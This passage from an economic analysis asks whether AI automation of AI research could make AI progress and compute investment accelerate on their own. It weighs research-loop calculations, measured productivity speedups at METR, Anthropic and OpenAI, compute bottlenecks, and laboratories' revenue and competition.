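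Using a single measure of capability is another simplification. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI methods, from broad capabilities, which produce value across the economy. The research loop needs only narrow ones. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but remain mediocre at most of the work that customers pay for. Research would then accelerate with little effect on output, and the investment loop would stay weak. Coding falls between the two, because AI laboratories both use it and sell it.

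### How close the research loop is to the threshold

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calibrate only the research loop, as the product of three quantities:

- The return to research is how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so have researchers and experiments, which gives a ratio of 1.
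- The productivity gain is how much one more index point adds to research effort. This is the unknown.
- The capability gain is how many index points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*, the base of natural logarithms). The estimate is 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 if each point raises productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

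The actual gain appears to be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues start from a fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, and spread it over the 16 index points that separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four, so each point added about 9%. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The strength of the research loop is then:

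1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

If researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, capability rises by 0.62 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 1.1). At 9% a point, that adds about 5.7% to research effort. With a return of 1, the extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 5.7% more efficient. The next round adds a little over 3%, and the gains shrink toward zero. The scale of the index doesn't affect the result, because halving the size of a point would double the capability gain in points and halve the productivity gain per point.

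The inputs to this calculation are quite uncertain. If productivity actually doubled, each point added only about 4% and the loop has a strength of about 0.3. The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would give a return to research of about 2.1 and a research loop strength of about 1.2, which is above the threshold.

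However, research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 2.1 and may still be close to 1. It is unclear from the data which side of the threshold the loop is on, though 0.6 is a reasonable central guess.

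Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising as models improve. They also warn that a strong loop may not last. If developing a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, total costs fall by about half and then stop falling until AI can improve the other process. They call such episodes growth spurts.

### What the investment loop would have to supply

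If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the investment loop would have to supply the other 0.4 for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the investment loop's strength, so the calculation below is only illustrative, though it uses their other numbers where possible.

A given increase in training compute should add as much capability as the same increase in algorithmic efficiency, so t is 6.5. Leave data out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries, so suppose that compute accounts for the other two-thirds of research spending and has two-thirds of the influence on research. The two investment expressions then add up to:

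6.5y + (6.5 × 0.67)y ≈ 10.8y

For this to equal 0.4, y has to be about 0.04. Each index point would have to raise output by roughly 4%.

That requirement looks easy for a single company to meet. At 4% a point, the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to nearly double a leading laboratory's budget. Revenue at the leading companies has been roughly tripling every year, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that such loops already operate inside firms. But better models explain only part of the revenue growth, since companies also hire sales staff, launch new products and take customers from one another.

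A gain of 4% a point is currently far out of reach for the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. With gains of that size, the strength of the investment loop would be close to zero.

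At the saturation point, AI investment moves from the company's situation to that of the whole economy. While AI takes up a small share of the economy, AI budgets can grow much faster than output by taking a larger share, and y is high. As spending nears its ceiling, budgets can grow only about as fast as output, and y falls towards its value for the whole economy. Early gains from automation postpone saturation if they let AI's share of the economy rise further than it otherwise would, which requires only a change in investors' beliefs, or if they make the economy itself grow faster.

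Adding 0.4 to 0.6 also ignores timing. A total above 1 means that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't show when. Cunningham and colleagues focused on the research loop partly because larger economic loops are slower. Better coding tools can help researchers within weeks, whereas new data centres take years, so any acceleration before 2030 would have to come mostly from the research loop.

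### Why postponement takes less than acceleration

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still postpone saturation, since each year of delay requires only a spending ceiling about 1.7 times as high. Suppose that the research loop has a strength of 0.3 and that each index point raises the spending ceiling by 5%. On the figures above, the investment loop then has a strength of about 0.5, and the total is about 0.8, clearly below the threshold. Now suppose that automation makes algorithms improve 1.35 times as fast from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030:

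1. Four years at that pace give 1.4 years of extra algorithmic progress.
2. With efficiency tripling each year, 1.4 extra years are worth about 10 index points.
3. Ten points at 5% each raise the ceiling about 1.6-fold.
4. A ceiling 1.6 times as high postpones saturation by about 11 months.

If each point raised the ceiling by only 1%, the same research speedup would delay saturation by about two months. AI progress is not self-sustaining in either case. The calculation also assumes that investors respond immediately and that factories can supply the chips, so both results are somewhat high for a speedup of this size.

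The length of the delay depends on how much faster research goes and how strongly budgets respond to better models. There is very little evidence on how budgets respond, and Cunningham and colleagues call for estimates of how laboratories' cost of raising money changes as AI becomes more capable. Research speed is easier to study, and several groups have tried to measure it directly.

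## How large the research speedup is so far

Published figures for how much AI helps programmers and researchers vary widely. In a 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, while an analysis of work done in January 2026 found time savings of up to about thirteenfold. The tools improved a great deal in between, but much of the variation arises because people measure different things under the name "productivity".

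### Four measures and a bottleneck

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to collect. Time saved is how much less time a task takes with AI than without it. Output per researcher covers the whole job, including planning, meetings and waiting for results. The speed of AI progress, meaning how quickly models improve, depends on compute as well as researchers.

AI's share of the code, the speedup in coding and the speedup in research can differ widely. In a hypothetical ten-day project, a researcher spends five days writing code and five choosing what to test, waiting for the experiments and interpreting them. If AI writes all the code in a tenth of the time, the project still takes 5.5 days, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done, the same gain as Todd's programmer. Even instant coding would raise the gain only to 2 times. If coding still took a tenth of the time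 but AI also halved the other five days, the project would take three days and the gain would be about 3.3 times.

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, and at least one AI company has already experienced it. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing more code. Anthropic's employees were also coming up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

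### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials give the cleanest measure of time saved, because chance decides which tasks get AI help. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with tools far weaker than today's. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

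The developers did not notice the slowdown and overestimated AI's benefit by an average of 40 percentage points, as METR (2026) noted when it later surveyed a larger group. The slowdown has since ended, but the misjudgement still matters because most of the evidence from 2026 consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. An 18% saving means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

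METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long any single task had taken. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

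Another way to estimate the speedup is to look at the tasks people choose to give AI. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. They completed those tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People tend to give AI the tasks it does best, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

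### What technical workers report

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced with it (value). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a gain in speed but adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

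The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. On one version, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is more informative than the level because consistent exaggeration would inflate all three numbers, though respondents may misremember the past.

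METR had reasons to think the answers were too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Few respondents worked on leading models, so the survey reflects what current tools do for skilled technical workers in general and is only a rough guide to gains at the leading laboratories.

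### Figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are much higher. In May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines and ignores their quality.

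In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would without any AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings on self-reports.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but the time saved far overstates their value because no manager would have assigned someone to them for that long.

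In one Anthropic test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI does best at this kind of work, where the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance.

Models' judgement about what to try next has improved less. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, leaving room for improvement, and asked models to propose the next step. A second model, shown how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time.

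OpenAI published similar data in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and its research organisation as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so a single agent running day and night would supply three a day. The ratio measures running time and isn't adjusted for how much the agents achieve.

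OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute grew a lot over the same period, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Agents still needed human help with difficult work. Over six months, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its usage figures.

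### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Turning any of these numbers into a research speedup requires a precise definition of "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a thought experiment in which a company loses all its AI tools, but every employee can think, write, code and hold meetings faster than before. The labour speedup is how much faster they would have to be for the company to be no worse off. Hiring four times as many people would help less than making everyone four times as fast, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some work can't be split up.

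On this definition, the essay's low-confidence guess for Anthropic is about 1.55x, far below the 4x in the staff poll. The essay criticises the company for publishing the higher figure with few details about how respondents understood the question. The estimate that each index point adds 9% to productivity is also based on the 4x figure. Self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%, so a speedup below 4x would widen the gap.

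Redwood Research then estimates how a labour speedup affects AI progress. If the compute for experiments stays the same, the research speedup is roughly the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55:

research speedup = (labour speedup)<sup>0.55</sup>

In this estimate, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The table applies the formula to figures from both organisations. METR's measure of value only roughly matches the labour speedup.

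| Source of the figure | Labour speedup | Research speedup | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4× | 1.20× | 1.14× |
| Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic | 1.55× | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2× | 1.46× | 1.31× |
| Anthropic's staff poll, taken literally | 4× | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| Needed to double AI progress | 5.3× | 2.50× | 2.00× |

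In the hypothetical project, AI wrote all the code ten times as fast and made the researcher 1.8 times as productive. If a whole laboratory gained that much, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast and AI would progress about 1.26 times as fast.

The power of 0.55 is a judgement, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a labour speedup of 1.55 would give a research speedup between 1.14 and 1.36. Forecasters also disagree about how large a labour speedup would double the pace of AI progress. The essay estimates about 5 and puts the AI Futures Project's estimate at about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take about ten times the gain it observed. If the fourfold figure measured a labour speedup, doubling would take a labour speedup of about 40, which Redwood Research considers far too high.

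Anthropic monitors its own pace of AI progress because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of that pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI, though there were early signs of possible acceleration. This result doesn't rule out a large labour speedup, because on the formula above even a true fourfold speedup would less than double the pace of AI progress.

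In the same document, Anthropic describes its use of AI as a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If discoveries are getting harder to make, AI may be speeding up research considerably even when progress is no faster than last year, because progress would have slowed without it.

Together, the figures from early 2026 suggest that AI made research about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. That range includes the 1.35 used earlier to estimate an 11-month delay in saturation. Speeding up research by that much would require a labour speedup of about 1.7. The research speedup may well be higher by now, because researchers have better models and use them much more than they did in the spring.

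### Whether experiments hold research back

One objection is that the formula overstates how easily labour can replace compute. AI can suggest many ways to improve a training method, but testing each one uses chips. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, extra ones will barely speed up its research.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily companies swap one input for another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, research needs both, and a shortage of compute eventually holds it back however many AI researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Their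 data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The first model treats all research compute as equivalent. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second model counts how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest AI models. As AI models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so its cost rises even as chips get cheaper. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

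The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

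In a 2025 post, Tom Davidson replied to the compute objection by arguing that large numbers of capable AI researchers could get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments better and running them at a smaller scale. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this reduction doesn't help, because better algorithms make the largest training runs more productive by the same proportion, and the experiments needed to improve those runs become more demanding.

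The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If AI gets better at predicting this, it can replace some compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that supports the sceptics. It found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small tests would miss some of those improvements. However, laboratories may have found methods that suit large models mainly because they were building ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

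An incident at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have plenty of experiments they would run if they had more chips. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to certain Astra training experiments fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The incident doesn't show how valuable the substitute experiments were, and OpenAI had to do without the ones it most wanted.

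A severe shortage of compute would weaken the first premise of the investment argument by making the speedup smaller, but it would also make additional compute more valuable. For example, suppose a laboratory's researchers have 100 ideas a month and enough chips to test 120. If AI triples the number of ideas to 300, research goes only 1.2 times as fast, because the laboratory can still test only 120. Chips for another 60 tests would then raise its output by half, whereas before AI they would have sat idle.

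To measure this trade-off more directly, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

### What investors can see

Investors also have to notice the speedup. They can test new models and read company reports, but they can't see how fast a laboratory would be working without AI. Model scores are a poor substitute because the speedup's effect on them is small compared with their uncertainty. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a research speedup of 1.27 would add only about two points a year to a company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.1 on its own version of the index spans 11 points, from 158 to 169.

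Larger changes are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's models have stayed above their old trend since Mythos Preview, and Anthropic interprets this as a single jump with no lasting increase in pace. The company has better indicators of research speed, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because they were sensitive. It also warns that these indicators lag, so even its own staff might miss a very recent acceleration.

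Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. In a piece about its business prospects, OpenAI used the 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how better AI makes more work worth doing. Investors might easily mistake that figure for a tripling of research output. Outsiders recently gained an independent source as well, when METR published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Press coverage of Anthropic's next models, including Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), mentioned the assessment.

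OpenAI's public targets are simpler for investors to follow. In autumn 2025, the company set out to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

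OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its usage data fit this modest definition, but the announcement gave no threshold that an outsider could check. The definition also sets no minimum research speedup, so a company could meet it with a labour speedup of 1.5 or of 4.

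OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher is still March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and OpenAI describes its progress as strong. That system is meant to advance AI research itself under human supervision, so success would be much stronger evidence of a large speedup. That evidence would come late for the investment argument, though, because a data centre that investors agreed to fund only after seeing it would not start running until about 2030.

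## Whether faster research raises the return on compute

Even with clear evidence of a research speedup, investors would pay for more chips only if they expected the speedup to make each extra chip earn more. A laboratory might order fewer chips if better algorithms let it serve the same customers with fewer.

### Cheaper tasks and the demand for chips

A company's AI agents might complete a million tasks a day, each using $2 worth of compute. If its researchers halve the compute that each task needs, and the company halves its price to match, its total use of compute will depend on how many tasks customers order.

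| Tasks a day after the change | Value of compute used a day | Change from $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | $1.5 million | −25% |
| 2 million | $2 million | None |
| 3 million | $3 million | +50% |

If faster research halves the compute needed for each task, total compute use rises only if demand for those tasks more than doubles. Put another way, a 1% cut in price has to increase orders by more than 1%. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many more uses for steam.

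The condition is harder to meet when compute makes up only part of the price. If compute accounts for 60%, halving its cost lets the company cut the price by just 30%. That smaller cut would still have to double demand, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. The company could also keep its old price. It would then earn more per chip but need half as many chips.

Better algorithms can also make a model more capable on the same chips, so that customers use it for work no earlier model could do, and this work can take a lot of compute. Anthropic's agentic products use more computing resources than its other products, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A customer who switches from asking a chatbot questions to giving it a day's programming may need many times as much compute, even if each step uses less than before.

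So far, demand for AI computing has grown faster than efficiency. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled, as it has in a typical year, the stock could do about nine times as much work as a year earlier at the same level of ability. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Some of that demand came from companies buying ahead of customers they hoped to have, so the shortage is better evidence of what developers expect than of what users will pay for.

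### More ideas to test

Automation also changes how much compute researchers can put to good use. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a laboratory whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. He uses Redwood Research's formula, but lets research compute vary as well:

progress = (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

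The proportional increase follows from the formula, in which the progress gained from one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute, raised to the power 0.55. If AI makes labour 1.55 times as productive, which is Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic, an extra chip yields about 1.27 times as much progress as before. Buying more chips lowers that yield, which returns to its old level once the laboratory has 1.55 times as much research compute. A company that was content with its balance of staff and chips before will therefore want 55% more chips for research.

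OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. For a company with that split, 55% more research compute means about 27% more total compute, or roughly three months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. A fourfold increase in labour productivity would raise total compute 2.5-fold, which is a full year's growth at that rate. Each increase happens once, and more growth requires a further speedup.

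The calculation assumes that each additional unit of progress is worth as much to the company as the last. If customers adopt new models slowly, faster progress will be worth less per unit, and the company will stop buying compute sooner.

Tadepalli was responding to METR's November assessment, which estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He calculates that AI's share falls below half once he counts the growth in research compute separately. That supports the second premise of the investment argument, since automation and chips increase each other's value. It also weakens the first premise a little, because some of the speedup credited to automation would have come from the extra chips.

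### What Kaplan disclosed about Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to the company, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan nonetheless described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

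Epoch AI's projection puts the largest training runs at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used less than a quarter of the compute that trend implies for the year's largest run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

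Three older Claude models illustrate how capability can rise without a better initial training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that run, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, accounted for much of the difference.

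Even if a laboratory could stay at the frontier with modest training runs, it might not need far fewer chips. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the company would need only about 5% less compute overall if those runs required none. The rest goes on experiments and serving users, where greater efficiency frees compute for more experiments and more use.

Anthropic's behaviour fits this. Its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year in November 2026, while most of its models that year stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in the same thread, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed that methods new in 2026 help about as much as tripling the compute. He also expected Anthropic's next big training run, which the company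 has put off until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That is less than he had previously forecast but five times his estimate for Fable 5. If his guesses are right, Anthropic is using its better methods to build a stronger model and is still increasing the compute.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace their work by agreeing to limits on a measure of initial training. He had reason to stress that a model's capability can't be judged from any single input, and he wasn't writing about investment. His remark about compute as a resource still matters, because the same article gives the best evidence that training a good model takes less compute than people thought.

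### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its prospectus made its finances much easier to follow. The company reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). The earlier figures in the table come mainly from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but Ehsan calculated the September figure.

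| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | 11× in 11 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9× in a year |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.6× in about two months |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 3.4× in about three months |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.5× in four months |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 1.14× in one month |

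Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription revenue, so one busy month can raise it substantially. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. That was about 12 times the $1.382 billion recorded a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025.

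The nine-month total of $33.2 billion implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. Revenue then grew 2.5-fold in the second quarter and 1.5-fold in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed the slowdown and thought growth was probably picking up in the fourth quarter. October's 14% rise fits that, since it would compound to nearly fivefold growth in a year. Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

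Revenue has grown faster than spending on compute. If Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold over the year while its revenue grew twelvefold, each dollar of compute brought in about three times as much revenue as it had a year earlier. The two growth figures don't cover exactly the same period, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much. An investor could take this as evidence that chips had become more productive.

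Programming tools account for part of this. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total that month. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Coding as a whole supplied more revenue, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, and those companies pay Anthropic for the usage.

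The coding revenue is good evidence that a laboratory can pay for compute by selling tools, but it is much weaker evidence about whether faster research earns enough to cover the cost of compute.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much the research speedup could have added to Anthropic's revenue. Redwood Research's guess implies that AI progress at Anthropic runs about 1.18 times as fast as it would without AI. After a year at that pace, its models would be about two months further along. When revenue is growing nearly fivefold a year, it rises by about a third in two months. So if better models explained all of Anthropic's growth, automated research would have made its revenue about a third higher. If they explained half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, the gain would be about 15%. Those are large sums for a company of this size, but most of the twelvefold growth would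 have happened anyway.

### Costs, rivals and copies

Higher revenue raises the return on compute only if costs don't rise just as fast. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters and its operating costs by $6.9 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.29 of extra cost. EconoTimes reports that compute is its largest operating expense.

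One quarter's results prove little, because a growing laboratory pays now for research and chips that will earn money later. Anthropic made $2.463 billion in the third quarter by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out some expenses. Mowshowitz regards the company as profitable and points to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The investment argument depends on Anthropic's profits once growth slows and it still has to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered.

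Competition could keep those profits down even if AI creates enormous value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them. Companies with close rivals can't raise prices to collect more of that value, as a company without rivals could, so most of it stays with their customers.

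Copying makes this worse, because developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that define the models, and anyone with suitable chips can then run them without paying the developer's price. A leading laboratory can charge a premium only until a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Kaplan's figures suggest that competitors can catch up with less hardware than people assumed, at least if they learn the methods. backslashN raised this as a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, but it matters just as much for profit margins.

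Suppose that a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. A nine-month lead leaves a profit of $4 billion. Now suppose that automation speeds up research at every laboratory, which improves the company's models but shortens its lead to five months. Its investment then only breaks even.

A laboratory may invest anyway, because it loses customers if it falls behind. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over improving AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Research automation is therefore very valuable to Anthropic, but it is worth less to the industry as a whole, because part of what one laboratory gains from a better model is revenue its rivals lose. This competition can keep compute purchases growing for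 years without raising their average return, as long as investors are willing to pay for them.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its work affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could therefore decide against a training run or a product that would have paid for itself.

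### If only narrow capabilities race ahead

The most serious threat to the second premise is a scenario that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which progress speeds up on narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, but not on the broad ones that most customers pay for.

They express this with one extra number, which they call a superelasticity. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by some percentage, and that percentage may shrink as algorithms improve. The superelasticity measures how quickly it shrinks. Suppose the research loop in narrow capabilities has a total strength of 1.1, enough to sustain itself. If every 1% gain in efficiency also lowers the effect on broad capability by 0.2%, the superelasticity is −0.2. Adding it to 1.1 gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so broad capabilities do not accelerate even though algorithms do.

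A shortage of data is one reason to expect a negative number. A computer can't easily score a negotiation, a hospital rota or a marketing campaign, and good examples of such work are scarce. Existing methods plus more compute might beat people at optimising algorithms long before they beat people at these other tasks.

OpenAI may offer a small example of better training methods only weakly improving useful abilities. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's models have been improving at text prediction four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do show no comparable acceleration. Researchers disagree about the reason, and companies measure prediction on different data.

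Cunningham and colleagues qualify this division. Narrow progress would probably cover most tasks that a computer can check, including mathematics and much of programming, and some of those tasks are worth a lot of money. A system built to do well on benchmarks might also discover methods that let AI learn from far fewer examples while it is in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But they also mention that automated optimisation may soon run into diminishing returns, because AI systems would find the easy improvements first and then slow down.

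The narrow scenario could leave demand for chips lower than if there were no speedup. The tasks customers already buy would become cheaper, but few new kinds of work would become possible. In that situation, halving the compute per task is least likely to double the number of tasks customers buy. Laboratories could then serve their markets with fewer chips than they had planned, and saturation would come earlier.

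Programming alone is probably too small a market to prevent this. Even the hundreds of billions of dollars that Todd expected from coding would fall far short of the $2 trillion a year that chip purchases could reach by 2030, and companies must also pay for electricity, buildings and staff. To justify this spending, they also need to earn money from AI that does work outside software.

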